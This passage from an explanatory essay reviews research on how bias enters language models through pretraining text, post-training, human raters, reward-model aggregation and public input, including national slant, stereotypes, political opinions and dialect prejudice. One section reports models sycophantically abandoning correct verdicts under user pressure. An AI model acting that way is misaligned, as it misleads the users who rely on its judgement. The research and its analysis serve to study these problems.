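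| Yi 1.5, 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's odds of favouring China rose from roughly even to about 18 to 1. Instructing it to answer as neutrally as possible weakened this preference but did not remove it. The finished Qwen also favoured an invented country called Zhaodong over one called Bretherland, so the preference did not come only from text about China's conduct.

The three Western models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4, all shifted against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven labs' models therefore moved in the direction associated with the maker's region, but a count from only seven labs is weak evidence. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A t-test, which also accounts for the size of the shifts, gave p = 0.032.

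GLM is a problem for both tests. Its base model favoured some countries over others much more strongly than the other base models did, and post-training made it more even-handed, whereas it made every other family less so. Bladon and Bent suspect that this "base" model had already learned from instruction data. They exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral, but they still include its shift in the tests of makers' regions. Without GLM, their figures would give p-values of about 0.22 and 0.07. The change in Qwen is large and clear, but the general pattern by region is only suggestive.

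The Chinese models also differed in their slant. Qwen favoured China strongly against the United States and Japan but only mildly against Indonesia. Yi favoured China against the United States but disfavoured it against most other countries. Scores also varied with language. Mistral, the one French model, disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and favoured it in French (+0.45). The English score is unreliable, however, because Mistral gave the two permitted answers only 9 per cent of its probability in that language.

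### State media in the training text

Pretraining text can also tilt a model towards a government. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 2 extra pretraining on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted news from state-controlled outlets and random Chinese web pages had a weaker effect in the same direction.

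A developer could include such articles without meaning to. In the Chinese part of a large open collection of web text, 1.64 per cent of documents shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in the collection.

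Waight and colleagues added a high concentration of this text to the training of a model that had seen little Chinese, so their experiment does not show how much slant an ordinary mixture of training data produces. They also asked about China's political system, whereas Bladon and Bent asked about conflicts and left out subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen. The two results are compatible, but "not the data" is clearly too strong as a general claim about national slant.

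A maker's region can influence a model in several ways at once. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* lists the choice of training text, the languages the model supports and the moderation policies that local norms or laws require, and describes them as hard to separate. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A government can therefore shape a model through the news it puts online and through the rules its companies must follow in post-training.

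### Stereotypes form early

The evidence on social stereotypes suggests that bias enters in pretraining. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues examined more than 780 checkpoints from several model families. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50 per cent means no overall preference.

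In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, this score rose most steeply within the first 7 per cent of pretraining, while the model was learning to predict ordinary text. Yahia and colleagues think models pick up stereotypes as they learn language, because a model learns language by learning which words tend to occur near each other, and stereotypes are patterns of that kind. In support of this, the models' preferences correlated with how often the relevant words appeared together in their own training text.

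Post-training changed the overall score very little. On a separate measure of preference strength, stereotypes about professions became 14 per cent stronger after post-training in OLMo 2 and 9 per cent weaker in Llama 3.2. The researchers also disrupted the word that names the group, which weakened the stereotyped preference. They then restored the original activity at one point inside the model and measured how much of the preference returned. Activity copied from the base model restored the preference in the finished model about as well as the finished model's own activity did, and the reverse was also true. This suggests that post-training left the underlying associations in place.

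Stereotypes that enter in pretraining are not necessarily easy to remove by changing the text. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 different mixtures of data. Removing Reddit from one mixture brought gender scores closer to 50 per cent on two tests, but moved the race scores on those tests in opposite directions. Blending two collections could also produce a higher stereotype score than either alone. The data are probably the source of the bias, but LeCun's claim that bias in data can be fixed looks optimistic here.

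### How much bias varies by chance

Two models trained on the same text can end up with different biases, because training starts from random numbers and takes the examples in a random order. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a small model, Pythia 410M, that differed only in these two random factors. The overall stereotype score varied by 3.94 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44.

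The second figure is less dramatic than it looks, since the test has only 72 pairs about physical appearance and 19.44 points is 14 of them. It still matters to anyone who compares two separately trained models and attributes the difference to their data. Bladon and Bent partly avoid this problem by comparing each finished model with its own base. But they had only one finished model per base, so they couldn't measure how much Qwen's preference would vary if Alibaba repeated the same post-training.

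### Swapping the example answers between models

A more direct way to separate the stages is to fine-tune different base models on the same example answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with two base models, OLMo and T5, and the two collections of examples normally used to fine-tune them. They trained each of the four combinations three times, with different random seeds, and tested for 32 cognitive biases. Most of these are errors of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate.

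The retrained models resembled each other more when they had the same base model than when they had the same example answers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the examples caused these errors. For instance, the original T5 and OLMo models erred in opposite directions when they judged whether an argument was valid, and most of the retrained models kept the direction of their base. On a standard measure of grouping that runs from −1 to 1, sorting the models by base scored 0.10 and sorting them by examples scored 0.03. Both figures are low, so the base model mattered more but did not explain most of the variation.

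The experiment has two weaknesses. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the base model's effect isn't necessarily due to the text. Itzhak and colleagues also trained only a small LoRA addition to each model, which may have preserved more of the base model's behaviour. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, which partly addresses the second weakness. None of this tests the influence of raters, because the experiment swapped only example answers.

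### Opinions on policy

Political opinions seem easier to change late in training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples from the training sets of three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set. For OLMo 3, the ratio was 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining text, 6.3 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. The post-training sets contained a smaller share of political documents, but the imbalance between left and right was greater.

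The researchers then asked the models about 239 policy statements from European websites that help people decide how to vote. Across eight policy areas, a model's positions correlated with those in its training data at 0.88 on average. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished one, though less consistently. Ceron and colleagues infer that the match with the training data came largely from pretraining.

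This correlation doesn't show which stage is responsible. The political positions in the four pretraining sets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, and the post-training sets leaned the same way. A model that learned its politics from any one of these sets would therefore appear to match the others.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, provide better evidence because they varied the post-training data themselves. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, each on one of two popular collections of example answers, then asked them questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. Training on WildChat raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a collection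 of synthetic examples, instead raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points. The people who assembled these collections wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no particular political aim.

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on two standard collections of preferences and concluded that this rarely changed the models' positions. They attributed this to the preferred and rejected answers, which usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style. "Rarely" may be too strong, since one training method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. Their explanation is plausible, though, and they tested it by creating pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When they marked the answer supporting immigration as preferred, direct preference optimization made the model much more supportive of immigration. The usual form of RLHF still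 had almost no effect, probably because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point.

Raters can therefore shift a model's politics only if they see answers that differ politically. If nearly all the example answers are neutral, raters with strong opinions may rarely see one that favors their views.

### Sycophancy comes from both stages

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracks sycophancy across 741 checkpoints of 30 open models. In one test, a person describes putting peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend has a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote a verdict as if the model had given it, then compared how often the model changed that verdict after the user disagreed and after a neutral reply.

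Most models gave way to users even before post-training. Post-training made some models more sycophantic and others less, typically changing how often they gave way by about 11 percentage points. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) similarly reports that, in one model, the components that carry a user's stated opinion existed before post-training, which then more than doubled the effect of the strongest ones.

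Post-training had much more influence on which questions a model gave way on. Huang and Cai tried to predict the fifth of the questions on which one large finished model, Tülu 3 70B, would be most sensitive to pressure. Predictions from its checkpoint at the next-to-last training stage were correct for 90 per cent of those questions, while predictions from another finished model built on the same base were correct for only 50 per cent. Two models built on the same base can therefore be equally sycophantic on average but fail on different questions.

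A bias that appears before post-training may not come from ordinary web text. Many developers end pretraining with mid-training, a stage that uses a smaller, more carefully selected set of documents and sometimes includes instructions with example answers. In OLMo 3 7B, sycophancy rose sharply soon after such examples entered the data. The released base model had already learned from answers that somebody chose, and the same may be true of GLM.

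Values learned early in training can also weaken later. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes models that acquired compassion for animals during mid-training. Later training in helpfulness weakened this value, while training in coding preserved it.

### What the tests can detect

Part of the disagreement about when bias enters may come from the tests, because base models are poor at following instructions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that the OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions. The test did not work on that model, so its answers can't be read as political positions.

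Bladon and Bent checked that most of their base models gave nearly all their probability to the two permitted answers, but a model could do that and still choose almost at random because it had not understood the story. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may sometimes make an existing preference measurable instead of creating it, though they think the size of Qwen's change makes it more likely that post-training created the preference. Huang and Cai screened their checkpoints with questions whose answers were known. A similar check could test whether Qwen's base model can tell who is at fault in conflicts with an obvious aggressor.

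Comparing the probabilities of two sentences suits a base model much better than asking it questions, because it learned to predict text. But the comparison is less informative about a finished chatbot, which might assign a sexist sentence a higher probability and still never write it. Yahia and colleagues also tried a test with multiple-choice questions. The smaller OLMo 2 models tended to pick particular answer letters whatever the question, even after post-training, which could hide their biases. Tests based on questions may therefore exaggerate how much bias post-training adds, while tests based on sentence probabilities may miss changes that users would notice.

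Even so, the tests are unlikely to explain all of the difference between types of bias. Bhatia and colleagues gave the same base models different example answers and got different political positions on the same questions. Yahia and colleagues used a measure that works at every stage and found little change in stereotypes. This is probably because associations between groups and traits occur throughout ordinary text, whereas the same text contains arguments for every side of a political question, and a base model has no fixed role from which to answer. Example answers give it a role, along with a habit of taking sides or staying neutral.

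### Separating raters, guidelines and example answers

Even if post-training did make Qwen favour China, comparing the base and finished models could not identify who was responsible. Example answers, raters, guidelines, safety training, AI judges and a reward model's inherited values may all have contributed. "It's the humans" therefore claims more than the study's design can show. Bladon and Bent say that they cannot separate these components, or tell a deliberate aim from a side effect of training for something else.

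One proposal is to test checkpoints from each stage of post-training, which would narrow down where a bias enters. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) did this for a preference for harmless options in OLMo 3. In the chat version, the preference appeared at the stage that trains on preferred and rejected answers, but the same stage had almost no effect in the reasoning version. The stage's effect evidently depended on what was being compared, since the chat version learned from comparisons of an assistant's replies and the reasoning version from comparisons of strong and weak reasoning.

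Comparing checkpoints alone still could not separate the effects of raters and guidelines, because both act at the same stage. To vary each ingredient independently, researchers could start from one base model and prepare two sets of example answers, two groups of raters and two sets of guidelines, giving eight combinations. Both groups of raters would compare identical pairs of answers, including pairs that differ on the question of interest, and half of each group would follow each set of guidelines. The researchers would train every combination at least five times to measure chance variation, producing at least 40 models. They would also need to use the same system prompt for every model, since xAI changed Grok's slant through its prompt alone.

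The effect of the raters would then be

average slant of the 20 models with raters A − average slant of the 20 models with raters B,

and the researchers could calculate the effects of the guidelines and the examples in the same way. They could also check whether the gap between the two groups of raters shrinks under stricter guidelines. To compare these effects with that of pretraining, they could repeat the experiment on a second base model that differs only in part of its text, as Waight and colleagues' versions of Llama 2 did.

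Bhatia and colleagues came closest to this design. They varied the example answers and the preferences separately, but in their controlled test they chose the preferred answers themselves, without raters or guidelines.

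## Does it matter more who the trainers are or how they are asked?

A developer who traces a bias to trainers' judgements can hire different people or change the job. A common proposal is to recruit a more diverse pool, which should help if people's backgrounds determine what they reward. It will help much less if one person gives different verdicts on the same answer, or if everyone in the pool works under the same pressure.

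### The case for identity

In 2022 Sap and colleagues studied how annotators' beliefs and backgrounds affect what they rate as toxic. According to the summary in *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated text in African American English as more toxic. A moderation system trained mainly on these annotators' labels could therefore leave up more abuse of Black people and take down more of what Black people write.

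Ratings of chatbots show similar differences. PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) contains scores that people in many countries gave to chatbots' answers. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports that these scores varied substantially with the raters' cultural background, age, gender and personal values.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, measured how much such differences change the outcome. They had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous chatbots at once and say which was better, then ranked 28 models within each group of participants. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first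 among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters. Participants also chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have asked for different things. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so a shift of two or three places could reflect a very small difference in preference.

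### How much of the variation demographics explain

Mohammadi and colleagues analysed 6,920 tweets in English and Spanish, each of which six annotators had judged as sexist or not. The paper's headline result is that demographics account for only 8 per cent of the variance in the labels. Elsewhere the paper describes the 8 per cent as demographics and residual error combined, and its figures suggest that all of it is residual error.

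The statistical model estimates the effects of gender, age, ethnicity, education and region separately. It divides the remaining variation among the tweets, the individual annotators and the two languages. A model of this type also includes a fixed variance for chance of π²/3, or about 3.29.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Individual annotator | 5.54 | 12.9% |
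| Language | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Chance | 3.29 | 7.7% |

Mohammadi and colleagues get their 8 per cent by subtracting the total of the top three rows, 92.3 per cent, from 100, so the result does not measure the size of demographic effects.

In the separate estimates, gender and age had no significant effect. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators of calling a tweet sexist, while annotators living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. People with the same demographics also differed greatly. By the variance in the table, an annotator one standard deviation stricter than their demographics predict has about ten times the usual odds of calling a tweet sexist. Some of the regional difference may come from missed idioms instead of values, since only 24 per cent of the people who labelled English tweets lived in an English-speaking country.

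Maurer and colleagues reanalysed four collections of labels for hateful, toxic or offensive text. In two of them, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself. Pei and Jurgens had earlier found differences by age, gender, race and education in one of these two. Maurer and colleagues suspect they found these differences because their analysis did not account for each annotator's personal habits. In that collection, 262 people supplied 13,036 labels, or about 50 each. An analysis that treats every label as separate evidence would count one unusually strict older man as about 50 strict older men.

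Identity still mattered in combination with other traits or with the content being rated. In one collection, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In another, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. But when the researchers split the annotators of a third collection into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. A developer who replaces one panel with another of the same make-up may therefore get somewhat different labels. The researchers' method shrinks small effects towards zero, so it may also have missed some real effects.

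A difference between groups of raters can still produce a large bias when it explains only a tiny share of the variation in their choices. Suppose two equally large groups compare the same two answers. One group splits evenly and the other prefers the first answer 55 per cent of the time. A rater's group then explains only a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation. But a developer who hired only from the second group would get a 55 per cent preference for the first answer, enough for RLHF to produce the strong slant in the earlier political example. Individual quirks largely cancel out over thousands of ratings, but a difference between groups does so only if the pool includes people who lean the other way. Similarly, mixed pairs of engineers cancelled out more of their errors in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment.

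### Ratings that may not be preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before asking whose preferences they express. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types.

| Type of response | What the rater is doing | Test | Suggested treatment |
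|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without having an opinion | Repeat the same item in a later session | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask the same thing in different words | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading the task, or choosing by position | Change the order of the answers and check for signs of confusion | Fix the task or screen the raters |
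| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view | Check that the view survives the other tests | Train on it and preserve real disagreement |

Repeating questions will not reveal every artefact. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and both will pass every consistency test. To detect this, researchers have to compare how different groups answer several related questions, or interview raters about what they think the word means. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) identifies another artefact, which arises when a rater finds two options reasonable but the form accepts only one.

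In PRISM, some people rated an identical exchange more than once. One of them scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57 per cent as non-attitudes, 32 per cent as constructed preferences and 9 per cent as artefacts, and judged that one case reflected a real but unsettled view. The percentages do not describe PRISM as a whole, because all 44 cases involved inconsistent scores.

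The researchers also used PluriHarms, a collection of prompts that 100 people scored for harmfulness. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7 per cent of the pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points.

In PluriHarms, inconsistent annotators leaned towards leniency, which does more damage than random errors would. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Mean ratings from the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half differed by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. The paper's summary reports this gap as the effect of the filtering, but removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half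 as much.

Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may be mechanical, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even removing people at random from a small panel would reverse some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model. But they found that demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so hiring different people is unlikely to fix it.

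The question that raters answer can have a very large effect. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained separate reward models on the two halves of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. When tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, the model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for the model trained on harmlessness. The two halves contained different conversations, so the question may not account for the whole gap.

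### Inside the rating work

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media in September 2026, reports that hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations with ChatGPT and rate its answers. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several possible answers. One guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human.

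A guide can't settle how warm is appropriate, so someone working through a queue of tasks has to decide. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reports that some of OpenAI's projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, and that companies have dismissed several for secretly using AI to do the work. Other contractors check for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, excessive dashes and very fast completion. Their instructions prohibit using detection software, because it is unreliable, and explaining their suspicions, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

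One dismissed contractor told Cox, "I felt no joy in the work". Another, who had trained models for various AI companies, either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. This person doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of others were also rating answers.

That is probably right if such behaviour is rare. Suppose honest raters prefer the better of two answers 80 per cent of the time. If one rater in ten always picks the worse one, the better answer still wins 72 per cent of comparisons. Secret use of AI could do more harm, because contractors who consult the same chatbot will share its biases. Cox's interviews can't show how common either practice is.

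Honest raters may share a tilt as well if they are all tired or distressed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* treats the preference that a reward model learns as an average over the states its raters were in. For example, if rested raters split evenly between a plain answer and a soothing one, exhausted raters choose the soothing one 70 per cent of the time, and exhausted raters supply 40 per cent of the ratings, the soothing answer wins

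0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58 per cent

of comparisons, however many people the developer hires. The strain could come from the answers themselves or carry over from other work, such as labelling violent material for the same contractor. The paper offers a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data. It also notes that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, not from people who rank chatbots' answers.

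None of these studies varied both the raters and their working conditions, so they can't show which has the larger effect. Changing the pool of raters helps when a topic divides groups and the existing pool is one-sided. But adding more raters of any background won't average out the effects of poor conditions or slanted instructions, like the samples xAI gave its tutors, because these affect everyone on a project.

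### Why a broader pool needs a rule for combining views

Even a representative pool of well-rested, consistent raters will disagree, and an ordinary reward model still has to give each answer a single score. Suppose that 55 per cent of raters rank answer A first, B second and C third, while 45 per cent rank B first, C second and A third. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but if raters compare all pairs equally often, the reward model puts B first.

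Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, a standard reward model ranks answers by their average wins, meaning the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to each of the others:

A: (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55

B: (0.45 + 1.00)/2 = 0.725

C: (0.45 + 0.00)/2 = 0.225.

This gives the same order as the Borda count, an old voting method in which each voter gives more points to candidates they rank higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the underlying mathematics back to Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to raters who differ in ways the reward model has no information about. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

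In this example, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that raters will choose B over A 63 per cent of the time, but they actually do so only 45 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, a model that began by giving A and B equally often would end up giving B about 200 times as often as A.

B has a reasonable claim to win. Nobody ranks it last, while 45 per cent of raters rank A last, and many people might accept the compromise on a contested question. C's influence is harder to defend, because every rater prefers B to C, yet A wins if the developer leaves C out of the comparisons. A developer can therefore change the winner by choosing which answers to show, even with the same raters and opinions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding near-copies of an answer can also change the result.

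Raters can also gain by misreporting their views. If A's supporters pretended to rank C above B, B's average would fall to 0.45 and A would win.

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose including this information makes each of the 20 per cent of users who need it 10 points better off and each of the others 1 point worse off. Users would gain 1.2 points on average, but 80 per cent of raters would vote against including it, even if the raters matched the users exactly.

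Simpler reward models can also go wrong because they cannot give every answer the score it deserves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that, when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the standard method can rank one answer above another even if every rater prefers the second. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), developers can prevent this by giving some comparisons more weight. The same paper cites a result that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair of answers.

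### Juries and separate rewards

In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, a method that makes explicit whose views count. A developer chooses what kinds of annotators sit on a jury, and the system predicts how each juror would label an item and combines the predictions. The method predicted labels better than a system that saw only the text. But *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that Gordon and colleagues did not compare it with a system that knew only which annotator had supplied each label. The gain may therefore have come from learning individuals' habits, with demographics adding little. *Beyond Demographics* also cites work in which systems that model individual annotators did no better than text alone at predicting new annotators' labels, so it is doubtful that a predicted jury can stand in for people the developer never asked.

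Simulating jurors with a chatbot costs even less. Mohammadi and colleagues told language models to judge tweets as a person of a given gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. With these personas, GPT-4o's accuracy went from 76 to 75 per cent in English and from 75 to 77 per cent in Spanish, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 64 to 58 per cent in Spanish. The researchers combined six simulated judgments into one for each tweet, so these figures do not measure how well each persona matched the group it imitated.

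A developer can also preserve raters' disagreement in the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which is wider where raters disagree or have judged by different standards. They trained it on both halves of HH-RLHF without labels showing which question the raters had answered. When they used the bottom of each range as the score, the best version scored the harmful reply higher on 13 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 25 per cent for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. This method nearly gives a veto to the raters who object most, which is sensible for dangerous requests but might produce very bland answers about politics.

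*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a separate reward for each rater, built from a small set of shared components, and an explicit voting rule to combine the results. The developer must still choose the rule, and each has drawbacks. For instance, some rules limit the effect of near-copies of an answer, while others limit the effect of dishonest voting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes giving answers in proportion to their support. In the earlier example, the model would give A roughly 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent, so two users with the same question could get different answers by chance.

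### Asking the public about the rules

Developers can also ask the public to help write the rules. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) invited 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The researchers sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, then scored each principle by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, which favours principles that both groups accept. A principle with 95 per cent support in one group and 50 per cent in the other scores 0.475, while one with 75 per cent support in both scores 0.5625.

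Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine social categories of a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them. The two models did equally well in mathematics and language. Neither model was closer than the other to liberals or conservatives, though the public's model more often declined to give political opinions. The researchers trained only one model on each set of principles, so they could not measure how much these results would vary by chance.

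*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process amounts to majority rule. The criticism is only partly fair, because every accepted principle scored at least 0.723 and so had at least 72.3 per cent support in both groups. But a minority too small or too scattered to form its own voting group had no such protection. The researchers also removed or reworded some suggestions and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

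OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different approach. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, and agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested and rejected or postponed others.

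The 80 per cent figure may overstate public support for the rules, because the model that applied them had learned from human preferences. OpenAI also chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected their views. The company continues to invest in public input, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, but it still decides what to adopt.

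Public input has the same two weaknesses as ratings. Participants in Huang and colleagues' study each voted on about 34 principles. They had probably never considered many of these, so some of their votes may have been non-attitudes. Recruitment can also introduce a slant. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that some funded teams found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with more support for how AI models behave. Most of the teams had serious difficulty reaching people across the digital divide.

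## Can bias from hidden sources be detected?

A developer can correct a bias by replacing its raters or rewriting its guidelines only if it knows they are the cause. Outsiders rarely have enough information to find out. A typical public collection of comparisons contains prompts, pairs of answers and raters' choices, but nothing about the raters. PRISM, which records their backgrounds, is an exception. Companies seldom publish the instructions they give raters, and xAI's became known through a news report.

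The people who test a model may also share the blind spots of the people who trained it. If a company's staff think racism means insulting statements about Black people, they will write guidelines against such statements and test for them. The model could pass those tests and still treat Black people worse in ways nobody on the team thought to check.

### Prejudice against a dialect

The best-known example concerns African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models texts in this dialect and in standard American English. Many of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" and another beginning "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models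 what a person who says this tends to be like, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to words such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

The models linked African American English with worse traits and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where one tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 per cent of speakers of the dialect and 62.1 per cent of speakers of standard English. They sentenced to death 27.7 per cent of murderers who used the dialect and 22.8 per cent of those who used standard English. These figures show unfair treatment of a group, but they don't predict real verdicts, because no court would decide a case on such limited evidence. Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text showed that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't fully explain the results.

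To see what feedback training changed, the researchers compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. They scored the adjectives each model most strongly associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt contained only the dialect, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, not a significant difference.

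Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training widened the gap between open and hidden stereotypes. The gap widened only because the open stereotypes improved, not because the hidden ones got worse. GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement. The gap matters mainly because it misleads testers. Anyone who asked GPT-3.5 directly about African Americans would have seen only positive adjectives.

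Newer models have the same prejudice, and testing one text at a time can understate it. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 rate paired tweets in two dialects for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The average gap between DeepSeek-V3's ratings of the two dialects was 52 per cent larger when it saw both tweets together, as it might when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect often increased the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier study, but both results could be right, because the earlier study named a group of people and theirs named a way of writing.

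A dialect test of a finished model can't identify which stage of training caused the prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that points to two stages. Deas and colleagues found that automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove much African American writing from pretraining text, leaving it in as little as 0.007 per cent of documents. Mire and colleagues found that reward models often give lower scores to such writing and are about 4 per cent less accurate on it.

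### Word associations in models that pass direct tests

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) defines implicit bias as bias that a model encodes internally but does not directly express in its answers to natural tasks. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, looked for implicit bias by adapting a psychological test of people's automatic associations. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and asked it to write one of two group names after each word.

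In one example, GPT-4 had to put "boy" or "girl" after 14 school subjects. It gave "girl" to seven subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" to seven, five of them in science and mathematics. The bias score is

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43,

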